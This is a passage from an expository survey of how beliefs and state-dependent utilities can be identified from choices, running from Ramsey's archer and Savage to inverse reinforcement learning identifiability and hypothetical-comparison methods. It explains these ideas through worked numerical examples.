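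The onlooker sees this rate of exchange jump when the prize for a miss reaches twice the prize for a hit. At that point she has no reason to prefer either aim, so she must be indifferent between hitting and missing. He concludes that £2 after a miss is worth as much to her as £1 after a hit. The rate of 8 then implies odds of 4 to 1 on hitting when she aims at the target, a probability of 0.8. If she could shoot in only one way, he would see only the rate of 8, which would also fit a probability of 8/9 and money worth the same to her whether she hits or misses.

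Ramsey wanted to calibrate a person's beliefs with an event whose occurrence the person didn't care about. Unlike ordinary bets, the archer's bets can show that she doesn't care whether she hits or misses, because she acts on any preference she has between the two.

The archer's influence also affects when she wants information. If a coin will decide which of two bets she holds, she would rather see it land before she shoots, so that she knows where to aim. Someone with no influence over the outcome wouldn't mind seeing the coin land later. The usual axioms require indifference to the timing, and Drèze weakened them to allow for people like the archer.

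An employer who misjudges an archer's utilities can give her a reason to miss. Suppose she needs money more after a miss, because she will have to pay for lessons, so a pound is then worth twice as much to her. Her employer offers £10 for a hit and £6 for a miss, assuming that this gives her a reason to hit. But £6 after a miss is worth as much to her as £12 after a hit, so she aims wide. *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (Grant and Karni, 2002) analyses contracts that backfire because an employer has wrongly assumed state-independent utility.

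### How much influence is enough

Baccelli states exactly what the onlooker needs. Let p_f(s) be the probability a person gives to state s when she holds act f. A rival account multiplies her utility in each state by a positive weight w(s) and divides her probability for that state by the same weight. The results are probabilities only if they add up to 1, so the rival needs weights for which

$$\sum_s \frac{p_f(s)}{w(s)} = 1 \quad \text{for every act } f.$$

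Someone without influence has the same probabilities whatever act she holds. There is then only one equation, which many sets of weights satisfy. Influence adds an equation for each different set of probabilities. Her original probabilities also add up to 1, and subtracting them gives

$$\sum_s p_f(s)\left(\frac{1}{w(s)} - 1\right) = 0 \quad \text{for every act } f.$$

Each p_f is a vector with one entry per state. If there are as many linearly independent vectors as states, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the only solution to these equations is for every bracket to be zero. Every weight is then 1, so the rival is the original account. The proof doesn't require her utility to be the same in every state, so it also works for the archer who is upset after a miss.

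Baccelli gives one example with three states that fails this condition and another that meets it. To make them concrete, suppose an arrow can land in the left half of the target, miss, or land in the right half. Each archer below has three ways of shooting, and the probabilities for each way are listed in the order left, miss, right.

| Way of shooting | First archer | Rival account of the first archer | Second archer |
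|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 5/8, 1/8, 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/12, 2/3, 1/4 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 3/10, 1/10, 3/5 |

The first archer's middle row is the average of the other two, so she has only two independent vectors. A rival with weights of 1/2, 1 and 3/2 fits all her choices. It assigns the same chance to a miss as she does, but it treats the two halves as equally likely, while she thinks the right half is three times as likely as the left. She can change her chance of missing, but the odds between the halves stay at 3 to 1 whichever way she shoots. The onlooker therefore learns her beliefs about what she can influence, but not about those odds.

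The second archer can also steer between the halves. Her three vectors are independent, so no rival fits. The weights that worked for the first archer would turn her probability of 5/8 into 5/4, which is greater than 1.

A person's influence helps an observer only if the person uses it differently for different bets. For example, an archer who cares more about her reputation than about any prize will aim at the target whatever she has bet. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, argues that someone with influence can behave in a way that is compatible with Savage's framework, in which case their behaviour will look like that of someone without influence.

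The argument also assumes that the archer finds every way of using her influence equally burdensome, which Baccelli calls a major restriction. If she dislikes aiming to miss, she will need a larger prize for a miss to make her do it. An onlooker who sees only her bets can't tell this dislike from a liking for hitting the target.

### Utilities that depend on the act

We must also assume that the rival uses the same weights for every act, though it may make money worth more in some states than in others. Without this assumption, the onlooker can rescale each act separately, as he did for Savage's bets. He could suppose that the archer has no influence and always gives a hit a probability of 1/2. A pound for a hit would be worth 1.6 to her when her bet favours hitting and 0.4 when it favours missing. A pound for a miss would be worth 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. This account assigns every bet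 the same value as the true one.

Baccelli says that the problem would be hopeless without this assumption, which earlier writers had left implicit. He also doubts that utilities specific to an act have any clear interpretation. They are strange in the rival above, but an archer might well feel that money is tainted if she won it by missing on purpose. Such money would be worth less to her only when she held a bet that paid her to miss. The assumption could therefore be false, although it is much weaker than Savage's assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state at all.

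### Whether influence is necessary

Drèze thought that a person's subjective probability can be defined precisely only "when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker". Drèze and Aldo Rustichini repeated in 2004 that beliefs can be separated from state-dependent utilities only if the person can influence the states.

Baccelli disagrees, because his proof requires probabilities to vary with the act but doesn't depend on why they vary. Suppose a spectator bets on the archer's shot without knowing where she is aiming, and thinks her chance of hitting could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. If he is an optimist, he values each bet using whichever probability in that range is most favourable to it. If money is also worth half as much to him after a miss, he values every bet exactly as the archer does, even though he can't influence the arrow. Baccelli points out that Drèze's model makes the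 same predictions as this kind of optimism, so Drèze's claim fails even within that model.

Theorists more often study cautious people, who value each act by its least favourable probability. This is *maxmin expected utility*, a standard model of aversion to *ambiguity*, or uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A cautious spectator values a bet at the smaller of 0.8x + 0.1y and 0.2x + 0.4y. His rate of exchange also jumps when y is twice x, so an onlooker can work out his utilities in the same way.

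Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, proves a more general result that covers most of the standard models of ambiguity. He describes the failure of identification under expected utility as a "knife-edge case" that arises from the theory's linearity. He illustrates this with health insurance. An extremely cautious woman judges a policy by the worse of its two outcomes, being injured or staying healthy, so she buys cover until the two are equally good. Suppose she has £30,000, and each extra pound after an injury costs her 25p if she stays healthy. If she buys £20,000 of cover, she will have £50,000 if injured and £25,000 if healthy. We can infer from her purchase that these outcomes are equally good for her, which we couldn't do if she maximised expected utility.

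Mononen requires the decision maker's uncertainty to be *full-dimensional*. Roughly, she must not be sure of the odds between any two states, or of any other fixed relation among the states' probabilities. The first archer's probabilities would not meet this condition, because the odds between the two halves of the target never change. In some of the more general models, choices identify differences in utility between outcomes but not whether one state is better than another overall.

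Separating beliefs from tastes would be useful in practice. Mononen considers a government that wants people to stop smoking. If smokers think that only heavy smokers get cancer, the government should give them information. If they find quitting too hard, it should make nicotine replacements easier to get.

These results help an observer less than the phrase "knife-edge" suggests. If someone puts the chance of a hit between 49.9% and 50.1%, the rate at which she trades one prize for another changes by less than 1% at the jump, which would be hard to detect in real choices. Baccelli adds that a set of probabilities inferred from choices may reflect both a person's beliefs and her caution. He also thinks it awkward for the revealed preference method that it can recover a person's beliefs only if she departs from expected utility, which many consider the standard of rational choice.

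### The same goal in two environments

IRL usually assumes that people maximise expected reward, so it can't rely on ambiguity, but it can rely on influence because actions change the environment state. However, the reward in IRL may also depend on the action, which is the kind of dependence Baccelli has to exclude. If the learner excludes it too, it can often recover the reward from a single environment, as Fu and colleagues did. Otherwise, it needs to observe the person in more than one environment.

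The woman who empties her bin shows how a second environment helps. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and empties the bin on 60% of evenings. After the drains block, emptying it clears the smell only one time in four, and she does it on 43% of evenings. In terms of value, emptying was better than leaving the bin by 0.4 and is now worse by 0.275. Let D be the value to her of a clean kitchen tomorrow instead of a smelly one, and c her reward for the chore itself. With a discount factor of 0.9,

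$$0.9D + c = 0.4, \qquad 0.25 \times 0.9D + c = -0.275.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.675D = 0.675, so D = 1 and c = −0.5. D is the same in both equations because she empties the bin equally often in clean and smelly kitchens. These are her true rewards, and the onlooker found them without assuming that leaving the bin is worth zero or that the action doesn't matter.

He did assume that her reward function stayed the same when the drains blocked. Unlike the choice of an anchor, this assumption has a testable consequence. The blockage must reduce the advantage of emptying by the same amount in a clean kitchen as in a smelly one. If it doesn't, no single reward function fits both records.

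Cao and colleagues solve the general problem. In a single environment, their formula for the reward left the values of the environment states free. If the person has the same reward function in both environments, the two formulas for it must agree:

$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} \tau_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s') - v_2(s) + \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} \tau_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s') = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}.$$

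The subscripts refer to the two environments. With n environment states and k actions, this is a system of nk linear equations in the 2n unknown values of v₁ and v₂. Adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so the equations can't have a unique solution. Cao and colleagues prove that the onlooker recovers the reward up to that constant if the environments are different enough.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "different enough" into a condition that a computer can easily check, and prove that it is necessary as well as sufficient. Let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. The condition is

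$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T_{1a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T_{2a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T_{1a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T_{2a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

The rank is the number of independent equations, so the condition leaves only one number free. In a test with 18 environment states and five actions, the condition held for all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments. It also held on a grid of 100 squares where the environments differed only in how often the agent slipped.

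### Two discount factors

The environments can even be identical if the people in them discount the future differently. In the two-state example, where every step ending in A earned 1, shaping added 9 for moving from A to B, −10 for moving back and −1 for staying in B. These additions cancelled out at γ = 0.9.

Suppose a second person has the same true reward but a discount factor of 0.5. For her, the bonuses from going to B and back total 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, so the shaped function no longer predicts the same behaviour as the true one. Under the shaped function, she would do even better to go to B and stay there, for a total of 9 − 1 = 8, since staying in A is worth only 2. Under the true function, she would stay in A, so an observer can tell from her behaviour which function is right.

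No other potential would do better. Suppose that some reward function fits both people and differs from the true one by potential shaping, where the potential is higher at B than at A by d for the first person and by e for the second. Shaping raises the reward for leaving A, relative to staying there, by 0.9d for the first person and 0.5e for the second. It lowers the reward for staying in B, relative to staying in A, by 0.1d and 0.5e respectively. The function is the same for both people, so 0.9d = 0.5e and 0.1d = 0.5e, which requires d and e to be zero.

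Observing someone's choices under different discount factors doesn't always identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that it does so if and only if a single environment would have been enough to identify a reward that ignores the action. It fails for the person who could choose only between a plum and a ticket for an apple or a pear. However much she discounts the future, we can't tell from her choices whether she prefers the apple or the pear, because she can't change the odds between them. The first archer likewise couldn't change the odds between the two halves of the target.

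It may also be hard to find two people who want the same things and differ only in patience. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person in an environment that changes over time, which is more realistic but still requires her reward function to stay the same.

### Deadlines and exclusion restrictions

A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Suppose the woman is moving out and doesn't care how the kitchen smells after she leaves. On her last evening, emptying the bin brings her no future benefit, so its advantage is just her reward for the chore, −0.5, and she does it with probability 38%. On the evening before, she can still expect to enjoy the clean kitchen the next day, so the probability is 60%. The onlooker can work out both rewards from these figures. Cao and colleagues prove that an onlooker who knows what the final outcome is worth to the person can use deadlines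 to identify her reward up to a constant, provided her actions affect the environment in enough different ways.

This calculation assumes that the date does not affect her reward. Econometricians call that an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some variable affects the future but not the current reward. If such a variable changes what she does, she must be responding to the future.

Exclusion restrictions can also help identify how much people discount. The two equations for the blocked drains show only that the discount factor γ times D is 0.9. Someone who values a clean kitchen at 1.8 and has a discount factor of 0.5 would act the same way. But suppose a new cleaning product works a day late, so emptying the bin tonight clears the smell the day after tomorrow. If the delay affects her only through the future, the advantage becomes γ²D − 0.5. An observed advantage of 0.31 gives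 γ²D = 0.81, and dividing by γD = 0.9 gives γ = 0.9. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 paper by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord, who show that certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor if people's beliefs are correct.

Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli study how to infer people's aversion to risk when the observer already knows their rewards. A single environment may not be enough for this either. Someone who prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 10 or nothing is averse to risk, but the observer would have to see her choose with other odds or prizes to find out how averse.

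### What no action can change

Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards remain ambiguous however many environments the onlooker sees. They consider *exogenous* variables, which change independently of the person's actions, such as the weather or the demand for a firm's products. As with the weather tickets, an onlooker can add any bonus for rainy days to the person's reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts, even if one environment is much wetter than another. In this respect, an exogenous variable is like one of Savage's states of nature.

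The ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody can control the variable. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm with 400 environment states (20 levels of capital times 20 levels of productivity) and treated productivity as exogenous. The rank was 552, short of the 799 required to identify the reward, but the reward function they recovered from two environments still predicted behaviour in a third, where productivity was far more volatile. They prove that such a prediction is reliable if and only if observing someone in the third environment would add no information about the reward. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, based on sales, capital and investment, they recovered it exactly.

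This otherwise harmless ambiguity could cause a serious mistake when a system has more power than the person it learned from. If the learned function happens to include a large bonus for rain, a system that can seed clouds will do so, and nothing in the person's behaviour would have been evidence against the bonus.

### Environments that barely differ

The rank condition assumes the onlooker knows each policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the condition isn't enough when the onlooker has only a finite record. In their example, someone prefers room 1 to room 0 and chooses between two doors at each step. In one building she ends up in room 0 three times in four, whichever door she takes. In another she ends up there one time in four, except that one of the doors in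 room 0 makes staying there slightly more likely.

Suppose that door raises the chance from 25% to 26%. The rank condition holds, but with a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 1, she avoids the door only 50.2% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference would avoid it 49.8%. An onlooker would need well over 100,000 observations to have a 95% chance of telling which preference she has. If he gets it wrong, and a robot uses the result in a third building where the doors in room 1 determine which room comes next, the robot will keep leaving the room she likes.

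Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. If we treat reward functions as points in space, those that fit one environment form a flat surface, and those that fit both environments lie where the two surfaces meet. If the surfaces are almost parallel, a small error in measuring behaviour can move this intersection a long way. Their theorem's bound on the error in a new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), where θ is the relevant angle between the surfaces, so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. In their simulations, agents crossed a grid in a north wind or an east wind. The learned rewards transferred better to new conditions when the winds were stronger, because stronger winds made the two environments less alike.

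An experimenter who can choose the environments should therefore choose very different ones. Villin and colleagues automate the choice for cases like a driving simulator, where road conditions are easy to change but an expert driver's time is scarce. Their algorithm first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where another demonstration would add the most information to what it already has. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The algorithm builds the reward from a known list of features, so it can't detect a feature missing from the list.

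### Other people as part of the environment

When people respond to one another, changing one person's behaviour changes the environment of the others. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it, such as a ranger and a poacher. The poacher's behaviour depends on his average reward given how often the ranger patrols each place.

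Suppose the ranger patrols a site on half of all nights. One poacher gains 10 there if the ranger is absent and loses 2 if she is present, for an average of 4. Another gains 30 or loses 22, which also averages 4. If staying at home is worth 0 to both, they visit the site equally often. If the ranger patrols on 90% of nights, the averages fall to −0.8 and −16.8. At β = 1, the first poacher still comes on about three nights in ten, while the second almost never does. The ranger can't predict this difference from the poachers' visits if she has only patrolled on half of the nights.

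Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of data from a single fixed strategy can guarantee the leader a good result. Their algorithm instead has the leader try whichever strategy would be most informative about the follower's reward. After K rounds, the leader's expected loss from misjudging the follower is roughly proportional to 1/√K, which is close to the best rate any method could guarantee. In an anti-poaching simulation, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried. Their model assumes that the poacher considers only the current night's strategy when he responds, but a real poacher who knew the ranger was experimenting might avoid his favourite site to mislead her.

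### Rewards that change with the environment

Baccelli's condition and the one for two environments have a similar structure.

| | Varied influence | Varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The act the person holds | The dynamics or the discount factor |
| What the onlooker solves for | A weight for each state of nature | A value for each environment state in each environment |
| Rank required, with n states | n | 2n − 1 |
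| What the person's choices can't reveal | Odds that she can't change | Her liking for anything that no action affects |
| What has to stay the same | Utility, whichever act she holds | Reward, whichever environment she is in |

The last row is the weak point of both proofs. Each begins by equating two descriptions of the same utility or reward. If the reward may change with the environment, the two formulas that Cao and colleagues equate describe different functions, so there is no equation to solve.

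The woman with the blocked drains might then not care about the smell at all. Emptying the bin might give her a reward of 0.4 when the drains work and -0.275 when they don't. This action-rewarding hypothesis, with a separate reward for each environment, fits both records perfectly. A third environment wouldn't refute it, because the onlooker could add a third reward. The archer who values money differently depending on her bet escapes Baccelli's condition in the same way.

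Sometimes the reward changes with the environment. Blocked drains might make the chore nastier by 0.1, for example, so that the advantage of emptying would be −0.375 after the blockage. An onlooker who assumed that her reward was unchanged would put the value of a clean kitchen at about 1.15 instead of 1, and the chore at −0.63 instead of −0.5. A small violation of that assumption therefore causes limited error here. The error would be far larger if the environments were almost alike, because the onlooker would be inferring the reward from a small change in behaviour that the violation could easily outweigh.

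The calculation also assumes that she understands both environments. Suppose she likes a smelly kitchen and believes that emptying the bin makes it smell, always when the drains work and one time in four when they are blocked. Her behaviour in each environment would be unchanged. She would soon notice such a mistake at home, but she wouldn't notice a similar mistake about her recycling. If the council swapped the containers and she switched accordingly, an onlooker could still suppose that she wants her recycling to go to landfill and misunderstood the system both before and after the change.

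Once she changes her behaviour to suit new conditions, observing her in varied environments rules out a function that rewards the same actions everywhere, but not one that changes in an environment nobody has yet observed. A household robot creates such an environment when it arrives, and a reward function that changes on that day fits everything she did before.

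## Asking about hypothetical cases and using indirect evidence

Someone can ask the woman what she would want on the day the robot arrives, before anyone can film her kitchen on that day. They can also ask about cases that will never happen, such as an operation with better odds than Mr. Smith believes it has. Economists have long distrusted answers to such questions because people lose nothing by answering badly. However, hypothetical questions can separate beliefs from utilities in cases where bets can't.

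### Fixing the probabilities in the question

The simplest method of this kind comes from Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*. It has three steps.

The theorist starts with Mr. Smith's ordinary bets. As before, they yield only a value w(x, s) for each prize x in each state of nature s, and this value is the product of a probability and a utility.

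The theorist then describes lotteries over pairs of a prize and a state, such as "a 90% chance that she lives and you get $5, and a 10% chance that she dies and you get nothing". The description fixes the probability of each state, so Mr. Smith can set aside his own beliefs about whether she will survive the operation. If his ranking of these lotteries satisfies the standard axioms for choice with known probabilities, it reveals a utility u(x, s) for every pair of a prize x and a state s.

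The last step is to divide. Within each state, the values from the bets must be a rescaled version of the utilities, and the scaling factors reveal his beliefs:

$$w(x,s) = c(s)\,u(x,s) + d(s), \qquad p(s) = \frac{c(s)}{\sum_t c(t)}.$$

This works only if the two rankings agree within each state, as Karni and Schmeidler's *consistency axiom* requires. Suppose two described lotteries give every state a positive probability and differ only in what he gets in state s. Each corresponds to an ordinary bet with the same prizes in each state but no stated probabilities. Unless he thinks s is impossible, he must prefer one lottery to the other exactly when he prefers its corresponding bet to the other's.

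In real bets, the downhearted Mr. Smith values a dollar paid if his wife's operation succeeds twice as much as a dollar paid if it fails. When the theorist tells him to suppose a 90% chance of success, he is indifferent between $5 on success and $90 on failure. Since 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and 0.1 × 90 = 9, a dollar must be worth half as much to him if she dies.

| | She lives | She dies |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a dollar in real bets, up to scale | 2 | 1 |
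| Utility of a dollar, from the described lotteries | 1 | 1/2 |
| Value divided by utility | 2 | 2 |
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These are his true beliefs, unlike the 2/3 and 1/3 that his bets alone suggested.

The described lotteries also show how much he wants his wife to live, which bets on the operation can't show. If he would accept a drop in her chance of survival from 50% to 49% only if he were paid at least $100 whether she lives or dies, then her survival is worth about 7,450 times as much to him as a dollar he receives in the case where she lives.

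Baccelli points out that the method also works for the cautious and ascetic husbands, but only partly for the devastated one. If he still doesn't care about money when a hypothetical lottery makes failure likely, the theorist learns that his indifference comes from grief rather than certainty that his wife will live, but not how likely he thinks failure is.

### Supposing only one probability

In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind published a less demanding version. The theorist picks one set of probabilities, and Mr. Smith ranks bets as if he believed them. Karni and Philippe Mongin object in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* that this set is arbitrary, and that the method therefore doesn't guarantee a unique answer about his real beliefs.

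This could happen if Mr. Smith can't fully adopt a probability he doesn't believe, and settles halfway between it and his own 50%. If the theorist tells him to suppose 50%, the two probabilities match and the method gives the right answer. If the theorist says 90%, Mr. Smith reasons with 70%, and is indifferent between $5 on success and about $23 on failure. The theorist, who thinks Mr. Smith is using 90%, will conclude that money is worth nearly twice as much to him if his wife dies, and will then infer from his real bets that he gives the operation a 79% chance of success.

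The consistency axiom doesn't reveal this mistake, because it compares prizes only within a state, and he always prefers more money to less. But Karni and Schmeidler's original system requires one utility function to fit his answers at every supposed probability. His answers at 50% and 90% don't fit the same function, so the theorist would at least find out that something was wrong.

Karni and Mongin also note that the original system can disagree with the standard method even when a state-independent utility function fits all of a person's bets, as with the downhearted Mr. Smith. They argue that in such cases the probabilities from the hypothetical questions are the ones that represent the person's beliefs.

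### Choices nobody can make

Some of the comparisons Karni and Schmeidler need are close to ordinary choices. Mr. Smith can say which of two bets he would take if he believed the operation had a 90% chance of success. But he also has to rank "$100 and she lives" against "$0 and she dies". He could never face this choice, because he would have to be certain both that she will live and that she will die. Baccelli calls these comparisons "impossible choices". They are less strange than Savage's redescribed acts, because each option makes sense on its own.

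Karni and Schmeidler anticipated this objection. They describe a football fan deciding whether to watch a match in an open stadium or on television. Before he hears the forecast, he can easily say what he would do if it gave a 15% chance of rain. They admit that it is hard to imagine him choosing between a wet afternoon in the stadium and a sunny one in front of the television. But people do make similar choices when they can influence events. For example, a traveller with life insurance who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes his chances of dying, so he has chosen between lotteries that give the same states different probabilities. They add that critics had made the same complaint about some of the acts in Savage's theory.

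The traveller example shows that people can understand such comparisons. It gives less support to the claim that behaviour could reveal them, because the theorist may not need hypothetical questions when someone can influence the states. Mr. Smith, by contrast, cannot influence the result.

Baccelli argues that for people in Mr. Smith's position, any complete solution has to use more than choices. For the devastated and downhearted husbands, this follows directly because their choices fit several sets of beliefs equally well. For people who violate Savage's postulates, he gives the example of someone to whom $x is worth x, −x, √x or −√x, depending on which of four events occurs. A method that relied only on choices would need a pattern in her preferences that holds across the events, and he doubts there is one. He observes that even state-independent utility is a claim about hypothetical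 preferences. It implies that the woman with the weather tickets is indifferent between "£10 and rain" and "£10 and no rain", which nobody can offer her as a choice.

Dreze and Rustichini also suggest using hypothetical preferences when a person has no influence over the states. Baccelli's conclusion stands for people who maximise expected utility, but he qualifies it in his later paper because the choices of some people who don't can reveal their beliefs.

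Asking Mr. Smith directly for his wife's chances would be simpler, but with Karni and Schmeidler's method half of the evidence still consists of real bets, which ties the answer to beliefs he acts on. The method also makes comforting lies harder to tell. If he wanted the theorist to report a 90% chance of success, he would have to work out that he should claim to value a dollar 4.5 times as much after his wife's death.

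### Betting on something else

A theorist can sometimes avoid asking about impossible choices by finding a related event that the person has no feelings about. The woman with the paralysed husband thinks he has a 10% chance of recovery, but her bets on it are misleading because money would be worth far more to her if he recovered. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) uses her bets on his treatment instead.

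Suppose a woman's husband is in a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo, and she hasn't been told which he got. She may hope he got the drug, but once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares. The theorist therefore offers her one set of bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers, and another that count only if he doesn't. A dollar is worth much more to her in the first set than in the second. But within each set it is worth the same whether he got the drug or the placebo, so her feelings about his health don't affect which treatment she bets on.

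Her bets show that she would give the drug a probability of 80% if he recovered and 40% if he stayed paralysed. She also knows that the overall probability is 50%. If r is her probability that he recovers, then

$$0.8\,r + 0.4\,(1-r) = 0.5,$$

so r is 0.25. This is higher than 10% because he may have had the drug. Her full beliefs are as follows.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
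| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If he had the placebo, his chance of recovery is 0.05/0.50, or 10%, which is what she would have believed without the trial. Once the theorist knows this, they can infer from the premium she would pay for insurance that money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

Tsakas calls the treatment a *proxy* and sets four conditions for using one:

- Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she has no stake in which treatment he had.
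- One possible result, here the placebo, leaves her opinion of his chances where it would have been without the trial.
- Her probability for each treatment matches the publicly known one.
- She thinks the treatment makes a difference to his recovery.

Her choices can test the last condition if the first one holds, but they can't test the other three. The method therefore still depends on a restriction, though a much more believable one than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers.

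The theorist's estimate would still be wrong if the drug had side effects that made money worth half as much to her after a recovery. Her bets would then suggest 67% instead of 80%, and he would put her belief at 25% instead of 10%. He could then look for a different proxy. Tsakas suggests a gene that half of all men carry and that affects nothing except recovery, or a hopeful prediction from a doctor who is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan.

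A proxy also has to be strongly related to the event of interest. If she thought the drug barely worked, her two figures might be 52% and 49%, which give r = 1/3. An error of one percentage point, measuring the first figure as 51%, would raise r to 1/2.

### Watching how choices respond to information

If someone makes the same kind of decision many times, an observer can use her responses to information instead of special bets. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, shows that when the reliability of the information is known, the variation in her choices can be enough to identify both her beliefs and her state-dependent utilities.

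Suppose a bank officer reads a credit report on each applicant. Reports are favourable for 80% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default. She lends whenever the report is favourable, which happens 60% of the time. If r is her probability that a typical applicant would repay, then 0.8r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.6, so r is 0.6. By Bayes' rule, a favourable report raises her probability of repayment to 80%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 30%. Since she lends at 80% and refuses at 30%, a default must be between 0.43 and 4 times as bad for her as a repaid loan is good.

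This could expose prejudice. If she refused applicants from some other group even when she thought they had an 80% chance of repaying, her reason could not be a low opinion of their finances. Lu suggests uses such as detecting biases in lending, hiring and medical advice.

Tsakas points out that his method and Lu's combine the same kinds of probability but get them from different sources. Tsakas asks the wife for the conditional probabilities and takes the overall probability from public facts. Lu estimates the overall probability from how often a person makes each choice, which requires many independent decisions, so Lu's method can't be used for one man's recovery.

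In the bank example, the calculation recovers the officer's belief only if she also expects favourable reports about as often as they arrive. If 60% of applicants would repay but she thinks only 40% would, the reports are still favourable 60% of the time. As long as she keeps lending when the report is favourable, the calculation gives the true figure of 60% instead of her estimate of 40%.

### Using answers without believing them

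People often do something different from what they said they would do, which economists call *hypothetical bias*. In *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) propose a way to use people's answers without assuming they are accurate. The researchers sort people into types by their answers, then look at what people of each type actually did.

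To see why this helps, imagine a study of how illness affects retirement. Half of the people in it love their jobs, and half dislike them. Of those who love their jobs, 10% would stop working if healthy and 20% if ill. Of those who dislike their jobs, 40% would stop if healthy and 60% if ill. On average, illness raises the chance of stopping by 15 percentage points. But 80% of the people who fall ill dislike their jobs, compared with 20% of those who stay healthy. In the raw data, 52% of the ill and 16% of the healthy stop working, a gap of 36 points. Comparing people who gave similar answers in an earlier survey brings the estimate back to 15 points, even if everyone exaggerated how long they would keep working.

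Méango and colleagues applied the method to a survey of older Americans. In 2016, some respondents under 65 estimated their chances of working two years later in various states of health, and the 2018 survey recorded what happened. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates from their actual choices were smaller and varied with age. Combining the two kinds of data gave results close to those from the choices alone. This suggests that people's inaccurate predictions distorted the estimates more than hidden differences between the healthy and the sick did.

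The method fails if different types of people give the same answers, for example because those who dislike work are embarrassed to admit it. It is also designed to predict behaviour, and does not determine whether people misjudged what they would want or what their circumstances would be.

### Comparing described behaviour

Value learning already relies heavily on hypothetical questions. A person looks at two descriptions or clips of behaviour, called *trajectories*, and picks the better one, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that explains her answers. Skalse and colleagues analyse a model in which her choices are Boltzmann-rational with respect to the trajectories' total rewards. They prove how much about the reward function would remain undetermined even with unlimited data of each kind they consider.

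| Data | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|
| Noisy demonstrations | Potential shaping, redistribution, and rewards in places she can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards in places she can't reach |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same, and the scale of the rewards |

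Redistribution disappears because a clip includes the result of each action. Demonstrations can't distinguish a woman who wants her packaging recycled from one who sorts it in the hope that a rare mistake will send it to landfill. The two women would give different answers if asked to compare a sorted bag that gets recycled with one that ends up in landfill. The clip fixes the result, just as Karni and Schmeidler's lotteries fix the probabilities.

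Short clips remove the ambiguity caused by shaping. Over a whole trajectory, the shaping bonuses cancel except at the starting point, but a single-step clip ends before they can cancel.

The woman who dislikes emptying her bin gets a reward of 1 that evening for leaving it in a clean kitchen and 0.5 for emptying it. At β = 1, if she compares one-evening clips of the two, she should prefer the clip in which she leaves the bin 62% of the time, although in real life she empties it on 60% of evenings for the sake of the next day. The learner can therefore measure her dislike of the chore directly from her choices between clips, without waiting for the drains to block.

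But this assumes that she judges only what is in the clip. If she also thinks about how the kitchen will smell tomorrow, she will choose the clip of emptying the bin in 60% of comparisons. The learner will then infer that she enjoys the chore, which is the mistake that comparing clips was supposed to prevent.

The results also depend on her making mistakes, and on why she makes them. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones, because her error rate shows how much better one trajectory is than another. If she never made a mistake, the learner could tell from single-step clips that she prefers recycling to composting and composting to landfill, but not whether she would give up guaranteed composting for an even chance of recycling or landfill. The learner therefore has to infer the strength of her preferences from her mistakes, and will get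 it wrong if she makes them for reasons other than the options being close in value. If inattention makes her pick at random on one question in five, the learner will estimate a true difference of 2 as 1.4, and a difference of 5 as 2.1.

A person's answers can also be wrong because she misunderstands the description. If a clip ends after showing a bag going into the left-hand container, she has to rely on her beliefs about where that container leads. Her answer then depends on both her beliefs and her reward function, just as her behaviour does.

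The person asked may misjudge a hypothetical case even if she understands it, as the Americans did when they predicted how illness would affect their work. Someone who has never lived with a household robot might say she would be happy for it to reorganise her cupboards, then find within a week that she was wrong.

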